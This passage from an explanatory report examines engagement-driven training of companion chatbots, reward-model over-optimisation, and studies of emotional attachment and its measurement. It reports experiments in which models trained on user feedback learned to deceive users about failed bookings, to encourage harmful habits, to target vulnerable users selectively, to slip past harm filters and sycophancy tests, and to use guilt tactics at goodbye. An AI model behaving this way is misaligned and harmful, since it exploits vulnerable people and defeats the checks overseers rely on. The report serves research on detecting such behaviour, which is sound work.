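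The training also made the model worse at mathematics and programming. Version 7 solved 50.5% of the problems in a standard mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary Llama model of the same size. On a test of basic programming, it scored 66.6%, compared with 86.0%. These declines may be acceptable in a companion chatbot, but they would not have shown up in engagement figures.

### The failure of version 12

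Version 12 had the highest score of any version on user traffic, where the reward model rated its reply above version 11's on 70.7% of prompts. On internal traffic the figure was only 43.7%, so by that measure version 12 was worse than version 11. In the A/B test, breadth stayed flat and depth fell by 2.9%. That fall is small but probably real, since the margin of error is 2.7 points.

Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the model toward replies unlike those the reward model had learned to judge. The reward model scored these replies too highly, and the chatbot had learned to produce them. The team also blames a surge in emojis, but it reports emojis in 16.7% of version 12's replies, a smaller share than in version 10, which did well. An outdated reward model could also have contributed, since the project's reward models went out of date quickly.

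The team had also trained a second reward model, partly as a check on the first, that evaluates both replies together and picks the better one. It did not reveal the problem, because it chose version 12 on 66.8% of user prompts. Two models that learn from similar comparisons can miss the same flaws, and only prompts from a different source exposed this one. The team could have calculated both win rates before anyone used version 12, so a company that checks for a gap between them can stop earlier.

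The team's new rule was to keep reward-model win rates below 65%, ideally near 60%, and to treat a large gap between user and internal traffic as a warning. The team reports that versions 13 to 15 stayed within these limits and did well. But version 14 reached 68.1% on user traffic and had the best breadth result of any version. Version 11 had earlier reached 66.5%, with an 18.2% gain in depth. A strict 65% limit on user traffic would have blocked the one failure and two of the three biggest successes.

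The gap between the two win rates separates the versions better. It was 27 points for version 12, about 11 for version 14 and less than 6 for every other version. But the pattern includes only one failure, so many rules made up afterwards would fit it.

The 65% figure is unlikely to suit another company, because a win rate depends on how good the previous model was, how accurate the reward model is, which prompts the team uses, and the method. If a system shows users the best of $N$ replies, its reply outscores a separate reply from the same model with probability $N/(N+1)$, ignoring ties. For best-of-4 that is 80%, so Chai's system would have broken Meta's rule, yet it brought more users back. Best-of-4 can safely reach a high win rate because it only picks from replies the model already writes fairly often, while reinforcement learning may reach the same rate with replies that were extremely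 rare before training.

Meta's method for finding the limit is more useful to other companies than the limit itself. A company can record win rates from two different sources for every release and compare them with the live results to learn where its own scores stop predicting those results. It can also save the model at several points in one training run and test earlier versions on users as well as the last one. This would show directly whether the final stretch of training helped. Comparing monthly versions can't show this because the data also change between them.

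All of these checks ultimately measure success by engagement. Version 12 counted as a failure because people used it less, so a version that increased use by making people anxious about leaving would have counted as a success.

### Later reports from Chai and Character.AI

Chai has since moved to the stronger methods. Chai Research dates its first use of reinforcement learning to May 2023, two months after best-of-4. It credits direct preference optimisation with 20% more engagement in March 2024 and GRPO with another 15% in March 2025. Chai Research's *AI Post Training* announces a further tenfold increase in computing power for reinforcement learning, now on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The company says the model keeps improving without levelling off.

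Whether this contradicts Meta's experience depends on which measure keeps improving. The reward model's score was still rising when version 12 failed, so a rising score would be no evidence that longer training is safe. Retention over a month would be much better evidence, and Chai has measured it before.

Character.AI also reported gains from fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning on open models. *Character.AI Enhances Engagement with New Open-Source Models* (Pinkston, 2025) gives the company's test results: 22% more time spent, 13% more sessions and 14% better retention among light users. Users also rated 60% more messages as positive. The company then released one of these models, PipSqueak, to millions of people. These results show that the tuned models held people's attention, but not how far another developer should take the tuning.

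Its successor, PipSqueak 2, drew complaints about repetitive conversations and overdramatic descriptions. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Character.AI responded in May 2026 with a temporary model, Pipsqueak 2 Yap, and planned to add its best elements to the main model after collecting feedback. Some users found the temporary model's characters more engaging and less flowery, while others still called them repetitive.

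Repetition is a common result of over-optimisation, but a different base model or different training data could also cause it. The feedback on Yap won't show which of these is the cause, because users had to switch the model on in their settings. People who do that are more likely to be unhappy with the standard model, so their opinions are a poor guide to how everyone else would react. A randomised test would avoid this selection bias.

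### Stopping when variety falls

MiniMax treats loss of variety as the sign that training has gone too far. Its role-play model, MiniMax-M2-her, first learns from invented conversations. Older models play both the user and the character, a reward model picks the best of several candidate turns, and another model regularly rewrites recent passages to remove contradictions and repetition. MiniMax deliberately samples unusual scenarios, after noticing that its collection contained far too many "domineering CEOs". This imbalance could have made all its characters more aggressive.

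In the next stage, preference training, the signals come from a large team of paid annotators who chat inside the live product as stand-ins for the users whose behavior MiniMax describes at length. The company sorts the annotators' feedback by how active they are, how they interact and the time of day, so that no one group's habits dominate. It then estimates which signals predict satisfaction and discards examples below a minimum quality standard, such as a broken reply that somebody enjoyed because it was funny. It trains the model on what is left, puts the new version into the product, and has the annotators start again.

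Using paid annotators makes consent simpler and gives the company more control over the data. Annotators may judge a plot twist much as a user would, but they are less likely to be using the chatbot because they are lonely, so their data is less likely to show how a clingy character affects a lonely person.

According to MiniMax, models trained on raw feedback drift either toward controversial, attention-grabbing content or toward a bland average. The company found that role-play models overfit quickly even on cleaned data, often by the second pass through it. It therefore tracks the entropy of the model's output and stops training when the entropy drops significantly. It does not publish the size of the drop that triggers a stop or the results of training for longer, so other developers who copy the method would have to find the threshold themselves. They can easily test the claim about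 the second pass by saving the model after each one.

Entropy can rise even as a chatbot's replies get worse. In the example with Ilse's three replies, entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.04 as "I always answer" grows from 10% to 45% of her replies, because the replies become more evenly spread. It falls below its starting level only later, when that reply has largely replaced the others. A company that tracked only variety would see an improvement while Ilse became possessive. To catch the change in time, it would have to look for possessive replies directly.

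## Testing whether the model has learned to manipulate users

A search for possessive replies can find none if the model writes them only to certain users. Ilse might tell most users to ring their sisters, but say "I always answer" only to those who seem lonely enough to like it. Researchers have produced this pattern in experiments by training ordinary models on simulated user approval. There is less evidence from real users, and it concerns milder behaviour.

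### The argument

In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, researcher Micah Carroll warned that training a chatbot to win people's approval gives it an incentive to get that approval "by any means necessary", including tricking them. The argument has four steps, and each depends on a different assumption.

1. Training makes a reply more likely if it raises the signal, for whatever reason. This needs users' behaviour to reach the weights, directly or through a reward model.
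2. A reply can change what a user feels, believes or does. Few people would dispute this.
3. Some of these changes raise the signal and harm the user. This needs people whose approval and interests come apart. Many people like agreement, rate a reply before its consequences arrive, or cannot see everything the chatbot did.
4. Training can find such replies. This needs the model to write them at least occasionally, because training can't reward a reply that never appears.

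None of this requires the model to intend anything. But the model can treat users differently only if their conversations differ. Suppose a manipulative reply gains $g$ points with vulnerable users, meaning those who would approve of it, and loses $\ell$ points with everyone else. If vulnerable users make up a share $q$ of the people whose conversations look alike to the model, the reply raises the average reward when

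$$qg>(1-q)\ell,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q>\frac{\ell}{g+\ell}.$$

If the gains and losses are equal, training encourages the manipulative reply only if $q$ exceeds one half. If 2% of users are vulnerable and nothing sets them apart, training will discourage the reply. But if 90% of the vulnerable users and 1% of the others mention having nobody else to talk to, vulnerable users make up 65% of the people who mention it, and training will encourage manipulating that group.

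### The founding experiment

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested the argument on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations so no run used the same one twice.

In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated every reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on both using Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which is related to direct preference optimisation but learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. The updated model then held new conversations, and the rounds continued until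 ratings stopped rising.

| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a habit such as gambling, drinking or theft | To encourage the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Good news about a booking, although the booking tool always failed and the user could not see the error | To lie that it had worked, ignore the failure, or talk the user out of booking |
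| Advice on risky acts | The conversation after trying something like smoking, which always turned out well | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had rarely misbehaved outside some of the advice conversations. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards was thinking of selling medicine from work to buy more cards, and the trained model called this a "temporary loan". Some habits also spread to settings the model had not trained on. After training on risky advice, it consistently lied about bookings.

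### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

In these runs every simulated user rewarded harm. This is least realistic in therapy conversations, because many people who want to stop drinking would rather hear something useful than an excuse to drink. The researchers therefore created two kinds of user for this setting. In notes from supposed earlier conversations, they described vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Only the vulnerable users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behavior.

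Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else proper advice. A post with the same title as the paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, reports that vulnerable users received almost the same amount of harm whatever their share of the population. The post suggests that the number of examples matters more than the share, just as a model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than 5% of its training text. Hillel and colleagues found much the same for planted votes. This is bad news for a large company, since 2% of a million users is 20,000 people.

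The word "gullible" might seem to give the game away, so Williams and colleagues tried other clues, with half the users vulnerable:

- Without any notes, but with vulnerable users openly looking for an excuse, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before.
- When the opening messages differed only subtly, the model struggled to tell users apart in one exchange but managed easily in two.
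- When the openings were identical, it could learn who was vulnerable only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.
- When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, it learned to exploit people who liked red. This also went faster than with "gullible", perhaps because that word makes the model more careful.

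The colour result is the most awkward for a tester, who would never think of checking it.

Reading the model's reasoning may not help either. The researchers asked a model trained with users of whom 10% were vulnerable to write down its reasons before replying. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme test, they told the model that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user. The model still recommended the drug, writing that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so these answers are little evidence of what went on inside it. But a monitor that looks for hostile intentions in the reasoning would mostly find expressions of concern for the user.

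### Two remedies and how they failed

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent all this by mixing safety examples into each round of training. The examples came from two public collections, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University. Harm fell slightly in some settings, but the examples did little overall, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data.

They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and discard harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a written list of principles, or a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off, and they tried using the discarded replies as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case, and the filtering still failed in two ways.

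In therapy talk and politics, the filter flagged most of the harmful conversations, yet the model still became harmful. Among the borderline replies that passed, the more indulgent ones had higher ratings, and the model apparently extrapolated from that difference. According to the team's post, the filter was rejecting almost every therapy-talk conversation by the end. A company that uses such a filter should therefore record the share of conversations the filter rejects. A rising share means the model is getting worse, even if the remaining training data look clean.

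In the booking and risky advice scenarios, the filter often failed to detect the harm. The researchers had told it that users could not see the booking tool and that hiding an error counted as deception. The filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to make users doubt whether they wanted to go. This is arguably worse, because users may never notice that the chatbot talked them out of a trip, whereas they would eventually discover that a booking was false.

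According to *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), more recent work has tried both rewards that specifically penalise deception and training in which models monitor themselves. Either method would have to pass the booking test, where blocking one tactic led the model to use another.

### Why standard tests missed it

The researchers gave the trained models two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. In one sycophancy test, the model gets a quiz question with a remark such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer, and the researchers check whether its accuracy drops. In the other, the model gives feedback on a poem, argument or solution, and they check whether its verdict changes when the user claims to like the work. In the toxicity test, the model completes unfinished sentences.

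Scores got slightly worse for the models trained on therapy talk or politics with only vulnerable users, but did not change for the booking model or the one trained with 2% vulnerable users. The risky-advice model became less sycophantic by this measure as its advice got worse. Adding safety examples to the therapy-talk training greatly improved the scores without fixing the behaviour, so a developer who relied on the tests would have wrongly concluded that the safety examples had worked.

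A quiz question contains no sign that the user is vulnerable, so nothing in it would trigger the behavior the model shows with vulnerable users. In the comments on the post, a reader asked what would happen if the tests included such signs, and was told that sycophancy and toxicity would probably be much higher. Any developer could easily check this.

### Does it hold up with other models?

Llama-3-8B was a small model even in 2024. Williams and colleagues repeated the training on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour rose considerably in those too.

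The closest replication is by Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on versions of therapy talk, risky advice and politics, with half the users vulnerable in each. Another model scored how harmful the replies were, and the researchers compared the scores for vulnerable and other users.

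Larger models were much safer in therapy talk (the rank correlation between size and the harm gap was −0.84) but worse in risky advice (+0.81) and politics (+0.72). To find out why, the team changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled therapy talk. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. The results came close to those for therapy talk only after the team also stated users' vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in their writing style. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit warning, but also to be better at noticing and exploiting a needy tone.

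Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training did about as badly in therapy conversations as the smallest chat models, so the protection came from earlier safety training and not from size alone. This fits the fourth step of the argument, since a model that rarely writes harmful replies gives training little to reinforce. The training method may matter for the same reason. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which compares several replies to one prompt. Williams and colleagues used KTO and picked the extremes from 160 different conversations, which made a rare harmful success more likely to enter the training data.

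The seven safety tests that the team examined also predicted little here. A sycophancy test gave a strong warning for risky advice but not for therapy conversations. A discrimination test predicted less harm in therapy conversations and more in politics.

The study confirms that the effect does not depend on one model or one training method. But its models date from 2023 and 2024, and its users were simulated. It does not show what would happen with the much larger models that companies now deploy.

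### Does it hold up with real users?

The original experiment also used scenarios set up to reward harmful replies. Williams and colleagues accept that real booking tools do not always fail and that risky acts do not reliably end well. They respond that they wanted to show what training can produce, not how often it does, and that a small minority of users who reward such replies is enough. This is a good answer on whether training can find manipulative replies, but it does not settle the third step, whether real people reward replies that harm them.

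Some user ratings do reward flattery, as OpenAI discovered with its April 2025 update to ChatGPT. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test in *PRISM-X*. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on ratings people had given chatbots' replies in 2023. Two years later, 530 of those people, from 52 countries, talked to the resulting models without knowing which was which. They rated a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings 4.3 points higher than the ordinary Llama on a scale from 0 to 100, and one also adapted to each person 5.8 points higher.

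The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy and 0.63 points higher on relationship-seeking, on a ten-point scale. Participants gave higher ratings to responses with more of either trait. After adjusting for length and the other traits, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a 2.3-point higher rating, compared with 4.9 points for specific, tailored content.

These shifts are modest, and the participants were paid volunteers rating conversations of a few minutes. Kirk and colleagues' result supports the milder part of the argument, that approval from real people pushes a model towards flattery. They did not test whether the models exploited vulnerable people or whether anyone came to harm.

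They also repeated the study with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as the people did, but picked the same favourite as the person they were imitating only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The simulated users also flattered the chatbot far more than people did and wrote in polished prose. Their conversations about emotional wellbeing were fairly similar, whereas real people's conversations varied more on this subject than on any other.

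When a real user became more flattering, the model's next reply tended to become more flattering too, but when a simulated user did, the reply became less flattering. A test with simulated users could therefore miss sycophancy that builds up over a long chat.

Few studies have looked directly at longer conversations. Williams and colleagues tried training on conversations of up to ten exchanges, but the training was unstable. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, had Llama 3.1 act as a therapist in open-ended chats with simulated users, some of whom wanted support for harmful choices. They then trained the model on its best-rated conversations and gave it a general test of deception.

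The study concludes that 10% biased users is enough to make a model more deceptive. The deception rate was 30.5% with 10% biased users, compared with 27.9% with none. On a test with roughly 180 questions, that is a difference of about five answers, and the rate fell to 28.8% with 20% biased users. With only biased users it reached 36.5%, which is better evidence of an effect. These results give some support to the idea that bad feedback in one area can make a model less honest elsewhere, but they don't support the 10% threshold.

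### How to test for it

Testers should report results separately for each kind of user. In the invented figures below, 2% of users are vulnerable, and the percentages show how often the model's replies were manipulative.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users | 2% | 31% |
| Other users | 2% | 2% |
| All users | 2% | 2.6% |

The overall figure hardly moves. The useful quantity is the change in the gap between the groups,

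$$(h_V^{\text{new}}-h_O^{\text{new}})-(h_V^{\text{old}}-h_O^{\text{old}}),$$

where $h_V$ and $h_O$ are the rates for vulnerable and other users. Here it is 29 percentage points.

Rare types of users need their own tests, because random traffic contains too few of them. If 300 independent conversations with vulnerable users show no manipulation, the true rate of manipulation for these users is probably below 1%. A random sample would need about 15,000 conversations to include that many vulnerable users.

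Testers can write such profiles in pairs that differ in one respect. One version of the nurse might mention friends at work, and the other might say that Ilse is the only one she talks to. The conversations should run for several exchanges, because the model sometimes told users apart only after the second. Invented profiles cover only the clues that somebody thought of, and real conversations could reveal others, even one as arbitrary as a favourite colour. A company with permission to use its logs can also look for people who gave a thumbs-up to replies that reviewers consider harmful, and test the new model on their conversations.

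A comparison between models is fair only if everything else stays the same. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses one user simulator, with the same prompts and settings, for every model it tests, though the simulator adapts its messages to each model's replies. To choose the simulator, five experts rated the realism of six candidates without knowing which was which.

Real conversations avoid some of the problems with simulated users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe an OpenAI method developed partly by researchers from the original manipulation experiment. They cut off a logged ChatGPT conversation after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction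 of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Its worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The method also generates only the next reply, so it cannot show a model gradually learning what a user will accept. The team still recommends stress tests for rare situations.

The choice of what to count matters as much as the choice of whom to test. "I always answer" contains no lie, so a test for deception would not flag it. In the booking experiment, counting lies would have made the filtered model look honest. The tester would have learned more by counting how many users got a ticket or at least knew the booking had failed.

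Whoever runs the test should repeat the whole comparison after every round of training. In the replication by Eshuijs and colleagues, one 4-billion-parameter model treated vulnerable users no worse than others through the first half of training. Then the gap grew sharply and became larger than in the smaller models.

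## Measuring attachment separately from engagement

A model can pass tests of its replies and still leave some users worse off after months of conversation. To detect this harm, a company has to study its users as well as the model's replies. Most companies already measure engagement, but they can learn little from it about how users feel about the chatbot or how the rest of their lives are going.

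| Term | Meaning | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | How much and how often someone uses the product | Return visits, session time, number of messages |
| Satisfaction | How good someone judges a conversation or the product to be | Stars, thumbs, ratings of liking |
| Attachment | An emotional bond with the chatbot | Sadness when a conversation ends, distress at losing the chatbot, preferring it to people |
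| Dependence | Feeling unable to do without the chatbot, or using it compulsively despite the cost | Questions about need, failed attempts to cut down and neglected obligations |
| Wellbeing | How someone's life is going, outside the chat as well as in it | Questions about mood, anxiety, loneliness and contact with others |

A widower, a student and a bookkeeper might all open a chatbot every evening. The widower talks to a companion for 15 minutes, feels less alone and goes to choir practice. His wellbeing has risen, and he could manage without the app. The student tries to say good night, but the character she chats with says it will be alone in the dark. She stays another half hour because leaving feels cruel, and she sleeps badly. Her engagement and attachment have risen, while her satisfaction and wellbeing have fallen. The bookkeeper comes back because the chatbot fixes his spreadsheets,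 but he isn't attached to it and would switch to a better one.

Their return visits look the same in an engagement report.

In psychology, attachment involves seeking closeness to someone, turning to them for comfort, or using them as a secure base, according to *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026). People are better off with such bonds with friends, so attachment is not a harm in itself. Researchers have to measure separately whether a bond with a chatbot does people any good.

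### Comfort for lonely users

The best evidence of benefit comes from experiments on loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned people to different ways of spending 15 minutes and asked them to rate their loneliness from 0 to 100 before and after.

| Activity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a companion chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 |
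| Talking to another person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot did about as well as a human stranger, though each of these groups had fewer than 60 people after exclusions. In a larger, week-long trial, the average score of the 314 people who chatted every day fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it. Their scores after chatting were lower than those of 362 people who only answered the questions, and clearly lower on four of the seven days.

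These scores come from the minutes after a chat. Loneliness also fell over the week among people who never used the chatbot, so the trial does not show that the relief lasted until the next day.

In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues gave the same GPT-4 model different instructions. The warm companion version reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and the plain assistant by 2.1, while a version that only handled grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion made no difference. The companion seemed to help mainly because people felt heard. A company that removed all warmth to prevent attachment would probably remove most of this benefit too.

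It is less clear how companion chatbots compare with people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which texting daily with a randomly chosen peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a companion chatbot. But participants had first met their peers briefly in person, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions.

Surveys of existing users have linked companion use to both higher and lower wellbeing. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which the positive link between companion use and wellbeing was strongest among the loneliest. It also cites work linking intensive use and weak support from other people to lower wellbeing.

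### Staying without enjoying it

People can also stay in a conversation for reasons other than comfort. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a character and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 responses per app and marked those that used guilt, pressure or a similar tactic to keep the user from leaving.

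The audit found such tactics in 59% of responses from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app, produced none. The conversations were short and the users were simulated, so real users may meet these tactics more or less often. The audit also cannot show whether the tactics came from training, the company's instructions or the characters' descriptions.

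The team then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults, who talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
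| There is one more thing to say before you go | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| The character grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| The user is leaving without answering | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| The character exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer, but enjoyment did not explain why. The promise of one more thing worked through curiosity, and the other tactics worked partly through anger. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued. In these, 75% of the users repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely.

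Guilt did not explain the extra messages either, so the experiment does not confirm the student's case. But the participants had talked with the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and people may feel guilty only after a longer relationship.

The clingy replies made people want to quit, so a company that tracked long-term retention might eventually drop them. The promise of one more thing kept people chatting about six times as long as a neutral farewell did, and it did not make them want to quit more. A company that tracked both session time and cancellations could therefore mistake this tactic for an improvement. Ilse's promise of a story tomorrow is a gentler version because it lets the nurse go to bed.

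### Approving of harmful advice

Asking users whether they were satisfied does not solve the problem, because people can approve of replies that work against them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to take the user's side and another to be less indulgent.

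People who got the sycophantic version were more convinced that they were in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the replies 9% higher, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. An experiment in which 804 people read invented conflicts produced the same pattern.

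Cheng and colleagues measured intentions after a single conversation, so the study does not show how many people later apologised or came back to the chatbot. The "dependence" in its title means trust and willingness to return, which is much weaker than being unable to do without a chatbot.

Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that might give users false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over personal decisions such as what to write to a partner. The most common type of severe case, in which the conversation risked distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

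In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for such harm. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes scored the riskier reply higher.

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. A few transcripts did show users who had sent messages drafted by Claude and later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Users give a thumbs-up before any such regret, so a company that wants to know about it has to ask them again later.

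### Growing attachment without growing benefit

To test whether a chatbot's manner causes attachment, researchers have to vary the manner and follow people for weeks. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues did this with 2,028 British adults, who talked to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025).

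The team controlled the chatbot's warmth by adding a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity while it wrote. A multiplier $\lambda$ set the strength, from −1 for a cold and formal chatbot to +1 for one that expressed feelings and tried to build a relationship. Each person got one setting at random. The table compares the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions. The first five rows use a scale from 0 to 100, and the last two use standard deviations, a measure of how much people typically differ.

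| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (consistent with chance) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 |
| Social health | +0.04 (consistent with chance) |

The relationship-seeking chatbots made people sadder to leave, but they were no more useful and did not improve people's lives. People found them 11 points more engaging than the other chatbots in the first session but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth, while sadness at the end of conversations grew. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" something more while "liking" it less, a pattern familiar from addiction research.

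For every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, an estimated one more will develop this pattern. The figure is an early warning, not a rate of addiction. The pattern consists of two trends over four weeks, and 23% of all participants showed it, including people with cold chatbots. Sadness also rose in every group, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

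The trial found no sign that warmth harmed the average person either. Its estimate for emotional health is precise enough to rule out all but a tiny average effect in either direction. People assigned to discuss personal matters ended up slightly worse off, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those assigned to discuss politics. But participants used the chatbot for only a few minutes a day for a month, which is light use for a companion app, and the trial was not designed to study people in crisis.

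Both liking and attachment peaked at moderate warmth, around $\lambda=0.5$, and the warmest version put people off. A company that adjusts warmth until ratings stop rising would therefore tend to stop near the point of greatest attachment. The team estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about $\lambda=0.3$.

In a second trial, 1,506 people each had a single conversation with a chatbot. A month later, the chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on how much they wanted AI companionship. A short test before release would probably miss an effect that takes weeks to build.

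### The heaviest users

According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, OpenAI had never studied its users' attachment to ChatGPT before it began working with the MIT Media Lab in 2024. The two teams surveyed users, analysed conversations and ran a trial.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) reports 4,076 survey responses, including 1,743 from people who had been among the thousand heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode on at least one day. These heavy users were slightly more likely than other respondents to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality, but most people in both groups did not see it as a friend. Voice mode had launched on phones, but the survey appeared only on the website, so it missed many of the people it was meant to study.

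The team also ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations, looking for signs such as affection, loneliness or pet names. Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users almost never triggered a given classifier. For a few people in the top tenth, the signs appeared in more than half of their conversations.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,539 people and paid them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Only 981 finished. Each person was in one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with a daily personal topic, a daily impersonal topic or a free choice of topic. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with family and friends, emotional dependence, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages other parts of life.

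The study's best-known result is that people who used ChatGPT more ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and with less contact with others, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. This does not show that heavy use caused the harm, because the researchers assigned the voice and topic at random but let participants decide how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might both talk to ChatGPT more and see fewer people.

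The link is also modest. Phang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.217 between time spent and change in social contact, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change. People with less social contact at the start used ChatGPT slightly more.

The randomised part of the trial is harder to interpret. People assigned the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those assigned text. Among people with similar usage, both voices were associated with less dependence than text, although the advantage shrank at longer durations. But the voice affected how long people talked, so comparing people with equal usage partly undoes the randomisation.

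Average loneliness and contact with others both fell slightly over the month. The study had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause. They first measured dependence after a week of use, so the starting value included any attachment that formed in the first few days.

Longer studies also have difficulty establishing cause. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people spent less time with others. The study corrects statistically for the 63% who did not respond to the follow-up, but it did not assign users to keep or give up their companions. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, reasonably treats dependence as documented in some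 groups but not yet measured across the whole population.

### Why live tests miss a rare harm

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer pointed out that this was about 1.2 million people, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. OpenAI was looking for exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This definition also covers much of what the table above calls dependence.

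Suppose a company gives a new model to 10,000 users and keeps another 10,000 on the old one. If 0.15% of users on the old model show heightened attachment, that group will have about 15 such people. If the new model makes heightened attachment a fifth more common, the new group will have about 18.

Counts of rare, independent events vary by roughly the square root of their average, so the difference between the groups will typically vary by

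$$\sqrt{15+18}\approx 5.7$$

people. This is nearly twice the effect the company is looking for. Even if both groups had the same model, the second would have at least three more cases than the first about a third of the time. Among 800 million people, the same rise would mean 240,000 more people with heightened attachment.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

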